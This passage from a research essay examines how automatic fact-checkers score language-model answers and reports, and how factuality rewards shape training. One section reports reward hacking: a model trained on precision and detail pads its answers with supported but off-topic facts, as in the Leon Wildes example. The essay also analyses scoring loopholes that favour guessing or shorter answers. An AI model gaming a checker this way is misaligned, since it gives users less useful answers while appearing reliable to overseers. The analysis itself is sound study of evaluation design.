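- E: It needs no citation, because it is common knowledge or the report derived it.
- F: It needs a source, and the report gives none.

The program verifies only types A to C. For B and C, a language model identifies the earlier sentence the claim depends on, and the program checks the claim against the sources cited there. Only 62.5% of the claims in types A to C have their own citation, but tracing the others back to earlier sentences raises the share the program can check to about 91%.

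This solves much of the problem of missing citations, but it can treat an inference more harshly than an unfounded assertion. In an example from Han and colleagues, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell, then says the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. The program classes this second claim as type C and checks it against the source on efficiency. The core of the claim has to be in that source to count as supported, so a reasonable inference fails if the source doesn't mention land. The report then asserts that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. This claim is type F, so the program does not check whether it is true. DEER separately measures whether claims that need evidence come with any, and the hurricane claim may lower the report's score there.

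The sorting is also uncertain. The inference about land could arguably belong to type E, as something the report derived, in which case the program would not have checked it either. When the researchers compared the program's sorting with that of experts, it scored 79 out of 100 for separating types A to C from the rest, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included claims. People also checked a random sample of 100 claims from types A to C against their sources and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported, but this provides no error rate for the other three types. In DEER, a judge model grades a report's reasoning separately, using a list of criteria and notes from experts.

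### The case for leaving opinions out

The designers of automatic fact-checkers have a good reason to exclude some sentences. A program that labels "You should buy now" as unsupported treats advice as a factual claim that lacks evidence. A reader who sees a factual precision of 50% will assume that the model got half its facts wrong, even if the unsupported half was all advice. If two models make the same number of factual errors, the one that gives more advice will look less reliable.

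In practice, SAFE extracted claims from 93.5% of the sentences in which the annotators had found nothing factual. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a case in which a program was given a polite opening remark about the user's question and extracted, for verification, the claims that the question was interesting and that it was important. No search result could sensibly support or refute either claim.

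The defense holds as long as people use the score to measure factual accuracy and know what share of the answer it covers. A program could report that share next to the score, so the house buyer would see "100% of the checked claims supported, two of four sentences checked". She would then know that the program had not checked the recommendation, though this would not make the recommendation more reliable.

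### When the score becomes a reward

When a fact-checker is used to train a model, the model can adapt its answers to the checker's rules. VeriScore was too slow for large-scale training. Checking an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims took about 60 calls to language models and a search engine, or around 100 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model to extract and verify all the claims at once, which made the process 6.6 times as fast, and proposed using it for training as well as evaluation. Its scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80.

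If the reward measured only factual precision, a model could score well by writing one safe fact and nothing else, so the faster program, like VeriScore, takes the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. But Song and colleagues count only supported claims toward the coverage target *K*, while Rajendhran and colleagues count every verifiable claim, supported or not.

With *K* at 10, an answer that makes only eight claims, all supported, scores 0.89. Adding two recommendations doesn't change the score, because the program skips them. Adding two false claims doesn't change it either, because precision falls to 0.8 while coverage rises to 1, and their harmonic mean is still 0.89. If one of the two added claims is supported, the score rises to 0.95. A model trained on this score would therefore do better by guessing at two more facts than by giving two good recommendations, provided that at least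 one guess is sometimes right.

Liu and Wang made verifiability a condition of the reward. Their model writes a list of claims, and a judge model applies the FactBench criteria to each. If the share of verifiable claims is 0.7 or less, the answer gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, each correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each incorrect one subtracts 0.6. The answer must also be relevant to the question and consistent with the model's reasoning.

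Under this reward, an answer with six correct facts and four recommendations gets −1 because only 60% of its claims are verifiable. Without the recommendations, it gets 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. An answer with eight correct facts and two recommendations passes the threshold, but the verification step still checks the recommendations. If it marks them incorrect for lack of evidence, the answer gets 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0, instead of the 3.2 it would get for the facts alone.

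Liu and Wang chose this design because they were training a model to answer requests for information, where users usually want factual claims, and because unverifiable claims would have made the reward less accurate. For such questions the design may do little harm. But the original argument for skipping opinions was that a model should not lose points for claims that evidence cannot settle. Under this design it does, and the penalty is the same whether the advice is good or bad.

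## Rewarding only supported facts: what happened to the answers

Calculating a reward on paper shows which answer earns more, but a model in training may never find the loophole, or may find a different one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Meta on VeriScore's counts and reported how its answers changed. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer had become much better at mathematics and programming but got more facts wrong, and the researchers wanted to fix this. On six collections of questions that call for long factual answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long reasoning.

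The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had it answer from memory. Only the checker could search the web. Another model was told to write 7,000 realistic training questions that depended on factual knowledge, such as how credit card interest is calculated and why some materials conduct electricity better than others. Questions like these rarely call for a forecast or a value judgment, so the experiment mostly shows how answers about ordinary facts change when the reward depends on support.

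### The reward and its arithmetic

VeriScore extracted *T* claims from an answer and found support for *F* of them. The reward was

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ·log(1 + *F*) + μ·*J*

where *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format got −1. For each question the model wrote four answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely.

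The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer makes no claims. An answer with nine supported claims out of nine scores 9/10 = 0.90. An answer with forty out of fifty scores 40/51 ≈ 0.78, although it contains more than four times as many supported facts.

The same term determines when adding a claim raises the expected score. If the new claim has a probability *p* of finding support, the expected score becomes (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2), which is higher than the current score, *F*/(*T* + 1), exactly when *p* is greater than the current score. An answer with nine supported claims out of nine scores 0.9, so the model should add a tenth only if there is more than a 90% chance that the checker will find support for it.

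That threshold applies to whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. Even a new inference with a 95% chance of being right will almost certainly lower the score if VeriScore extracts it and no web page states it.

The second term rewards detail at a decreasing rate. When λ is 0.01, the shorter of the two answers above still scores higher, 0.92 to 0.82. When λ is 0.1, the longer one scores slightly higher, 1.16 to 1.13.

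The third term used the untrained model as a judge. It wrote its own answer to the question, compared it with the answer being scored, and decided which was better. With μ at 0.1, winning this comparison adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision. Since VeriScore skips forecasts and advice, this comparison is the only part of the reward they can affect.

### True facts about the wrong thing

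Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different terms switched on. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. All figures are averages over the six collections of questions.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
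|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims. But it also has the lowest win rate, with GPT-4o preferring the untrained model's answers almost two times out of three. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

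In an extreme case from an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he is an immigration attorney, that specific details about his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information about immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but only one of its facts was about Wildes.

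This is a clear example of a model replacing claims it can't support with claims it can. Anyone could have checked the missing claims by looking up the lawyer's career, but the model had too little information about this lawyer. The reward treats a fact the model lacks the same as a conclusion that no page contains. Both are unlikely to be supported, so the model does better to write about something else.

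The relevance term largely removed the problem. With it, the win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 points. The researchers chose this version as their main model. In their headline results, its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. It was not directly rewarded for the extra detail, because the detail term was switched off (λ = 0). When the researchers added that term with a weight of 0.1, the number of supported claims rose to 44.2, but the win rate fell back to 45.7%.

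A model's preference is a weak measure of relevance. GPT-4o may favor an answer for its style, and the main model had been trained to score well with another judge model, which may have helped it score well with GPT-4o. The main model's average win rate also hides some variation, with 65.2% on one collection and 47.1% on another. Chen and colleagues did not have people rate the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 to check each one. They also acknowledge that a model trained on VeriScore may adapt to its quirks, which matters because the final measurements also used VeriScore, although in its original, slower form.

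### Did the answers get shorter?

In Chen and colleagues' results, training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but only because unsupported claims fell by more than half. Still, a model could also raise the first term by making fewer and safer claims, and Chen and colleagues warn that optimizing for factuality alone can lead to much shorter answers.

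The 1 in the denominator may be part of the explanation. One supported claim out of one would score 1.00 under plain precision but scores only 0.50 here, compared with 0.90 for nine out of nine and 0.98 for forty-nine out of forty-nine. A model can therefore raise its score by listing more safe facts, until the next one is too likely to be unsupported.

The answers also got shorter at an earlier stage of the same project. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had the untrained model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question. The resulting model made 17.5 supported claims per answer, a quarter fewer than before, and its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%. Fine-tuning also taught the model to write a passage of reasoning before each answer, so the choice of examples may not explain the whole drop in claims. But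 we would expect a drop, because answers with fewer claims have a better chance of a perfect score.

The researchers also tried a simpler method that trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. They picked pairs with a large difference in precision but similar length, because the more factual answer tended to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to write short answers. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, and the number of supported claims rose slightly above the untrained model's. But even with length controlled, training for precision alone produced answers that GPT-4o rated lower, with a win rate of only 37.8%.

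### Detail is not depth

One published example shows how precision can improve. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented details, including a riot in 1839 that killed 13 patients and a job as a staff psychiatrist for the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The trained model left all of these out. Instead of giving the emergency department 170,000 visits a year, as the first answer had, it described the department only as one of the busiest in the city. It also added the hospital's address.

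The answer is better without the riot. But the trained model's answer also contains a lot of padding, such as the statement that the hospital changed by "adapting to the needs of the city and the advancements in medical science." A fact-checker will find little to verify in a sentence like that, and any claim it does extract will be so general that it is easy to support. The reward therefore gives a model no reason to replace the padding with an explanation of how or why the hospital changed. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their results, and it doesn't show how common padding was or whether training increased it.

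None of the figures from this experiment measures depth. Detail means the number of supported claims, and relevance means what a judge model preferred. An answer that listed thirty supported facts about a hospital without explaining anything would count as more detailed than one that gave ten and explained well how they fit together. Chen and colleagues had another model label the strategies in the trained model's reasoning, and synthesis, explanation and comparison were among the common ones. But the labels describe the reasoning before the answer, so they don't show how many conclusions reached the answer.

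To test directly whether answers become shallower, researchers would have to count the inferences, explanations and forecasts in answers from before and after training, and ask experts to judge their quality. The comparisons of answers with and without citations measure only whether the model picked the right option, or how much of a reference answer it reproduced. A lower score means the answers lost something, but a steady score is harder to interpret, because an answer can lose its best conclusion and still contain every fact in the reference.

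### Training a model to cite

Asking a model for citations can make its answers less correct, as can asking it for solutions that are easy to check. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model, one fine-tuned on answers with citation markers and the other on answers without them. The version trained with markers gave less correct answers. The researchers tentatively suggest that the markers disrupt patterns the model learned in its original training, because it has to attend to symbols such as "[3]" at the expense of what the sentence is about.

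In their tests, correctness mostly means coverage, such as how many of the expected answers or claims appear in the response. A drop therefore means that the model left out more of the reference answers' content. Yu and colleagues also report that the loss is avoidable. Their method gives each marker a representation of the document it points to, so the model no longer treats the marker as an empty symbol. Averaged over three question collections, this method scored 24.3 for correctness, compared with 22.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and its citations were much better.

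Another comparison in the same study may matter more for an evidence requirement. When the model was given five documents and asked for an answer with citations, it scored 35.3 for citation quality and 22.1 for correctness. When it was given short extracts instead, citation quality rose to 48.5, but correctness fell to 11.6. Short extracts are easy to cite accurately, but they probably leave out much of what a full answer needs. A score based only on citations would have ranked the second method well above the first, although its correctness score was about half as high.

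Yu and colleagues' method had the best average on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But a method can do well on one measure and much worse on the other.

### Asking a model to cite

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, left their models untrained and changed only how they had to answer. Using two small open models, they compared answers without citations to answers in which every claim had to be followed by a document's identifier and an exact quotation. They tried three ways of getting the quotations:

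- "Asked" means that the prompt requested them and nothing enforced the request.
- "Repaired" means that the software replaced a nearly correct quotation with the closest passage from the document.
- "Enforced" means that the software blocked any word that departed from the document, much as GopherCite's did.

The questions came from BioASQ (biomedicine), ExpertQA (questions by experts in 32 fields) and ASQA (ambiguous general questions). The yes/no scores show how often the model gave the right verdict, and the others show how closely its wording matched a reference answer.

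| Questions | No citations | Asked | Repaired | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| BioASQ, short fact | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, list | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| BioASQ, summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ExpertQA, list | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summary | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
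| ASQA, short fact | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |

Most scores are higher with citations, which suggests that citing does not always make answers worse. The gains are largest in biomedicine, where a short fact or a list often appears in a document almost word for word. Summaries of the experts' questions did not improve. Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that citations help most with short, verifiable answers and less with long, free-form ones.

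Some of the gains may be overstated. Quoting keeps a model close to the wording of its documents, so if the reference answer uses similar wording, the score can rise without the answer becoming more useful. The researchers also removed about 850 questions from ExpertQA and ASQA because the documents gave only background and no explicit evidence for an answer. As with GopherCite, this left the questions that had something to quote. Even then, the models failed to produce valid quotations on ASQA about 40% of the time after several attempts, and the system returned a fixed message saying it could not answer from the documents.

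On yes/no questions, both collections show the best score when the prompt merely asked for citations, and lower scores when the software enforced them. Yeginbergen and colleagues call the high scores an artifact, because the models often answered yes or no without citing anything and the researchers don't count a correct answer without evidence as a success. That is reasonable for a study of citations, but the score depends only on whether the yes or no was correct, so the models also gave fewer correct answers when they had to quote. On the experts' questions, enforcing quotations lowered the score from 60.7 to 38.5, well below the 49.0 for answers with no citations.

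A yes-or-no answer often sums up several pieces of evidence, and there may be no single passage that states it. That could explain why requiring a quotation after every claim does harm here, but the figures aren't enough to establish this. The biomedical score more than doubled when the prompt asked for citations, which is too large a jump to attribute to citations alone. The different prompts may also have affected how clearly the models answered yes or no.

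*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about video, audio and documents, found a larger loss on a simpler task. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 72.3% of multiple-choice questions about short videos correctly. When the researchers also told it to cite the relevant seconds of the video after each sentence, its accuracy fell 17 points to 55.3%, and only 31% of its video responses contained a valid citation.

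Of the model's 120 responses about audio clips that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Yan and colleagues tested whether the model had relied on the seconds it cited by replacing them with silence and measuring how much less probable its response became. They also silenced the same number of seconds chosen by their own method, which uses the model's internal attention. This had about three times the effect, so the model was often relying on a different part of the clip from the one it cited.

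The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. When MiniCPM-o 4.5 had to cite, its score fell from 77.0% to 75.7% on the same kind of video question and from 76.3% to 70.7% on audio. The seconds of video it cited also mattered more to its responses than those that Yan and colleagues' method picked out. All the models in these comparisons are small, and a more capable model may well manage to cite and answer at the same time. Because the questions were multiple-choice, these figures measure only the models' choices, not whether their explanations became shallower.

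### How much text a citation covers

An evidence requirement must also specify how much text counts as one piece of evidence. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, complete documents divided into numbered chunks, which the models cited by number. The chunks ranged from 1 to 32 sentences, and the text stayed the same however it was divided.

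Citation quality depended strongly on the size of the chunks. The best size for each model improved it by 18% to 59% compared with single sentences, while correctness changed by only −2.3% to +4.4%. Wang and colleagues didn't test answers without citations, so their result can't show how citing itself affects correctness.

In one example, the model correctly answered a question about the family of Alberic III. When it had to cite single sentences, it cited the one that named Alberic and left out the neighboring sentences that established the relationship, so the citation did not support the answer. When the same sentences formed one chunk, the model cited that chunk, which did support the answer.

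Claims that depend on a longer passage were the worst affected. For statements where the 70-billion-parameter model cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, its citation score was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight. Chunks of 16 sentences worked best for summaries of government reports, and chunks of four worked best for questions that require combining separate facts.

Wang and colleagues did not train any models on these scores. But a rule that counted a claim as a failure unless a single sentence supported it would often fail a correct claim that combines eight sentences, and would usually pass one that repeats a single sentence.

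Longer citations give the rater more to read, but short ones may save less effort than they seem to. In the range of 8 to 15 sentences, models restricted to single sentences cited about nine for each statement, and the judge model rated only 30% to 39% of them relevant, so a rater would have had to find nine scattered sentences and discard about six.

### Four search engines in 2023

Well before these experiments, a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues found an apparent conflict between accurate citations and useful answers. People rated how helpful and informative each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before checking its citations. Citation precision is the share of an engine's citations that supported the sentence beside them.

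| Search engine | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The correlation between citation accuracy and answer usefulness is −0.96, close to the minimum of −1. The engine with the most accurate citations gave the least useful answers, and the most useful answers came from the engine with the least accurate citations.

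The audit covered 1,450 questions, but the correlation compares the engines' averages, so it rests on four data points. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to slightly above 0, so the data are just barely compatible with no relationship. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.78. Perplexity.ai beat NeevaAI on both measures, so the two engines in the middle go against the trend. All four usefulness ratings also lie within 0.28 points of each other.

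More data of the same kind wouldn't establish cause and effect, because the engines differed in several ways, any of which could have affected how useful the answers seemed. They had different language models, search results and designs. NeevaAI declined to answer almost 23% of the questions, while the others answered nearly all of them. YouChat rarely cited anything, and only 11.1% of its statements had full support, so its precision figure is based on a small number of citations.

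Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for the correlation, which is that copied text is nearly always supported by its source but may not answer the question. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited. One question, from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, was "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" The search mostly returned pages about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied sentences from them, so its citations were accurate but its answer was about the wrong kind of evolution. Three years later, the Meta model similarly answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law.

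Few pages answer the essay exam questions directly, so the engines had little to quote. They sometimes copied something irrelevant and sometimes made statements that nobody could check from the citations. Citations fully supported only 44.3% of their statements on these questions, compared with 58.5% on Google searches that had an answer in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds nothing that answers the question, the engines write unsupported statements of their own.

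## Deep research reports: conclusions drawn from many sources

Suppose the house has oil heating. A council notice bans vehicles over 7.5 tons from the bridge into the village, starting in March. The local oil supplier's website lists its smallest tanker at 12 tons. A model that has read both pages can warn the buyer that this supplier can't reach the house once the ban starts. The warning is a synthesis claim because it follows from the two pages together but appears on neither.

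A deep research system searches the web on its own, reads dozens or hundreds of pages and writes a long report with citations. Conclusions drawn from many sources are a large part of what people want from such a system.

### Wikipedia's ban on synthesis

Wikipedia's editors have faced synthesis claims since the early 2000s, and they chose to ban them. Their policy, "No original research", forbids an editor to combine several sources into a conclusion that none of them states. An editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has published that argument about the subject of the article. The ban also covers implied conclusions. One of the policy's examples is a sentence that gives the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace and then the number of wars since its founding. An editor could find a source for each half, but together they suggest that the UN has failed, a conclusion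 found in neither source.

The policy makes an exception for routine calculations, such as working out a person's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly. This exception would cover the running time of the film trilogy in Rashkin and colleagues' example, but not the warning about the tanker.

The ban protects an encyclopedia that anyone can edit under a pseudonym. Readers can't judge the writer's expertise, and the other editors may know little about the subject. When somebody adds a private theory of gravity, an editor can remove it for lacking a source, without finding the mistake in the physics. The ban also makes it harder to mislead readers by arranging true sentences.

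Wikipedia's policy also excludes correct conclusions that nobody has published yet, even obvious ones. This works for an encyclopedia because historians and scientists draw the conclusions elsewhere and editors summarize them later. But nobody is going to publish an article about oil deliveries to the house buyer's address. A deep research system that followed Wikipedia's policy could give her the weight limit and the weight of the tanker, but she would have to notice the problem herself.

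### Insight and factuality in MiroEval

If conclusions are hard to back with evidence, we might expect the most insightful reports to have the worst factual scores. In *MiroEval*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored these two qualities separately for 13 deep research systems, using reports they collected in March 2026. All 13 systems wrote reports on 70 text-only tasks. Another 30 tasks came with attachments, which some systems couldn't handle. Only 15 of the 100 tasks mainly called for listing or verifying facts, while the rest called for work such as recommendations, comparisons and explanations of causes.

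A judge model graded each report's insight against criteria written for that task. To measure factuality, a program extracted the report's verifiable statements, such as quantities, dates and events, and a second model searched the web for evidence on each one and labeled it right, wrong or unknown. A report's factuality is the share of its statements labeled right, so the benchmark counts unknown statements as failures.

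The table gives the results of five systems on the text-only tasks.

| System | Insight | Factuality | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 54.8 | 72.6 | 1,972 | 191 | 459 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 2,838 | 338 | 910 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.3 | 83.3 | 3,335 | 170 | 496 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 |

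Kimi and Manus seem to illustrate the two risks in setting an evidence requirement, unsupported interpretation and shallow analysis. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the second-highest insight score of the 13 systems but one of the lowest factuality scores. Manus had the lowest insight score but was more accurate than Kimi. Ye and colleagues suggest that Manus's reports favor factual caution over depth, while Kimi's contain interpretations that can't always be supported.

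But a system can do well on both insight and factuality. MiroThinker-H1 had the highest insight score and the second-highest factuality score. Across all the systems, Ye and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between factuality and overall report quality, which includes insight, rather than the negative correlation that a forced trade-off would have produced.

MiroMind developed both MiroThinker and the benchmark, and half of the 70 text-only tasks imitate queries from internal tests of MiroMind's research system. OpenAI's system is therefore the more convincing counterexample, with the highest factuality score and an insight score well above average. The correlation between insight and factuality is 0.47 across all 13 systems, but it falls to 0.23 without the three versions of MiroThinker and to about zero without OpenAI's system as well. The results count against a forced trade-off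 between insight and accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the two go together.

### The same counts under two rules

We can calculate factual precision under both scoring rules from the raw counts. The first column differs slightly from the published factuality scores because it pools all the statements, while Ye and colleagues averaged over reports.

| System | Unknown counted as failures | Unknown left out |
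|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 83.4% | 95.1% |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 81.8% | 95.9% |

Kimi gains 19.5 points from the change of rule and Manus gains 16. The gap between them shrinks from 8.5 points to 5, so a large part of Kimi's apparent inaccuracy comes from statements that the checker couldn't settle. The rest comes from statements that the checker found wrong, which were 13.8% of those it settled for Kimi and 8.8% for Manus.

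Even if the checker made no mistakes, the true share for Kimi could be anywhere from 66.7%, if every unknown statement is false, to 89.3%, if every one is true, so neither column shows how much of a report is true. Counting unknown statements as failures gives the bottom of that range. Leaving them out gives the true share only if they are as accurate as the other statements, which is doubtful because obscure facts are harder both to verify and to get right.

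The choice of rule also affects the ranking. Claude rises from tenth place to sixth, and MiroThinker-H1 overtakes OpenAI's system for first. The difference at the top is too small to matter, since repeating the check on the tasks with attachments moved one system's factuality by almost four points, but Claude's rise is harder to dismiss. Training on the first column would push a model like Claude to make fewer statements that are hard to look up.

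The program extracted only statements it classified as verifiable, so a conclusion like the one about the tanker may never have reached the checker. Kimi's 1,256 unknown statements are therefore not a count of its unsupported insights. Doubao, another Chinese system, had the most unknown statements (1,393) but an insight score of only 62.7.

Kimi's reports were six times as long as Manus's but contained only about twice as many verifiable statements. The extraction program may have missed more statements in long reports, but much of the additional text was probably explanation and interpretation. If so, Kimi's factuality score hardly covers the parts of its reports that led to its high insight score.

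### Search can weaken the argument

Comparing finished products can't show how the demand for evidence affects a report, because the products differ in many other ways. Han and colleagues came closer by running the same models with and without web search. Experts made the tasks by turning very difficult exam questions into report topics and removing the answers. A judge model graded analytical soundness from 1 to 10. A separate score, information integrity, measured how well sources backed the claims.

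| Model | Soundness, no search | Soundness, with search | Integrity, no search | Integrity, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 | 4.44 | 1.14 | 5.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 | 5.14 | 2.27 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.21 | 6.05 | 2.11 | 5.57 |

With search, the claims were much better supported but the analysis was somewhat worse. Five full deep research systems did no better on analysis, scoring between 4.74 and 5.56 for analytical soundness. They scored higher for format and style, between 7.05 and 7.51.

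Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument less clear. A model may organize its report around what it has found instead of what it was asked. But the tasks may also have favored models without search, because an expert can answer exam questions by reasoning from general knowledge. The loss was small for GPT-5.2, which also served as the judge.

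Newer systems may have overcome much of this. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine systems in the fall of 2026, including OpenAI's, which by then ran on GPT-6. The systems rank in almost the same order on evidence as on reasoning, with only two pairs of neighbors changing places. OpenAI's system and LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, took the top two places on both measures. OpenAI's system led on evidence, with 86.1 out of 100 to LongCat's 83.6, and LongCat led on reasoning, with 82.6 to 74.8.

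Some of the researchers work at Meituan. The same judge model produced both sets of scores, so a generally impressive report may have received high marks for everything. The judge's preferences on evidence matched a human reviewer's in only 59% of 80 comparisons. Still, neither this study nor *MiroEval* suggests that a system has to give up good reasoning to get good evidence.

### Working links and unsupported claims

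Citations in these reports are less reliable than they look. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. A reader who clicks on a link will usually find a relevant page and may not check whether it supports the claim.

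The share of supported claims fell as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues explain the decline as information overload, in which a model with too many sources attributes facts to the wrong ones.

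Their method may be another cause. The program splits a report into sentences and compares each with one cited page at a time. A sentence scores 0 if the page contradicts it, doesn't contain the facts or leaves the judge uncertain. If a model cites both the council notice and the supplier's website for its warning about the tanker, each page supports only half the reasoning, so the sentence could fail twice even though both citations are correct.

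A model that reads more pages has more opportunities to combine them, so synthesis claims may account for some of the decline. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because misattributed facts are also common. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to recheck each failed sentence against all its sources together.

### Joint evidence and missing premises

*CompareDR* lets its judge model combine several pieces of evidence to support a claim but forbids it to add premises that the evidence doesn't contain. A source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support.

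This rule is more permissive than Wikipedia's, but the warning about the tanker still fails it if the two pages are the only evidence. They don't establish that the bridge is the only way into the village, or that the weight limit applies to deliveries. If there is a second road, the warning is wrong even though both citations are accurate. A careful system would add a map and the full text of the notice. Together, the sources would then support the warning, and a rater could confirm it in a minute.

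The ban on missing premises penalizes an answer and also encourages the model to look for the fact its conclusion depends on. Wikipedia's policy gives a writer no reason to do this, because it would forbid the warning even if every premise had a source.

The rule still leaves the judge to decide which premises are missing, and in practice that depends on what the judge happens to think of. Every argument relies on some background knowledge, and nobody would demand a source for the fact that an oil tanker can't cross a river without a bridge. A strict judge could reject almost any conclusion by finding another unstated assumption, while a lenient one could assume there is no second road without noticing.

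A system can also respond to missing evidence by narrowing its conclusion. One task in *MiroEval* was to identify the main employers of graduates from China's leading universities. MiroThinker-H1 found that the public records were incomplete and mixed companies with government bodies. It concluded that the records supported a list of likely major employers but not a reliable top ten. Two other versions of MiroThinker drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support.

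### Recording the path to a conclusion

A long report may contain hundreds of conclusions, and a rater can't reconstruct the argument for each one. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, therefore propose that research systems should record it as they work. The record would be a graph with three kinds of entry:

- a source, with the relevant excerpt;
- a reasoning step, labeled as deduction, induction or synthesis;
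- a claim, with its place in the report.

Links between the entries show which ones support or contradict others. A reader who doubts a claim could follow the links back to the passages it is based on.

Rasheed and colleagues also propose four measures of how well this works. Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources. Soundness is the share of citations whose source implies the claim. The third measure is the share of contradictions between sources that the report discloses, and the fourth is the time an expert needs to verify a claim. They consider a system auditable only if checking its work takes much less effort than doing the work.

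The time measure is especially useful because a rater with ten minutes can't use a complete record that takes a week to read. But the soundness measure still checks each claim against one cited source at a time, so the warning about the tanker could have perfect coverage and a soundness of zero. The proposed graph records each reasoning step with its inputs, so a checker could fix this by testing whether all the inputs together imply the result.

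*Super Research*, by Dong, You and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark that scores whole chains of reasoning. For each of 300 difficult questions, experts and models built a graph that connects facts to intermediate insights and then to overall conclusions. A program looks for these elements in a system's report and checks whether unbroken chains of citations connect the conclusions to the facts. The best of 12 systems, many of them now old, scored 24.8 out of 100 for logical consistency.

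Dong and colleagues multiply the share of properly supported conclusions by the share of the graph that the report covers. A report that covers 30% of the graph can score at most 30, even if its reasoning is flawless, so the result above doesn't mean that three quarters of the conclusions were unsupported. The program also looks only for conclusions that are already in the graph. A report would get no credit for a correct conclusion that the experts had missed, much as under Wikipedia's policy.

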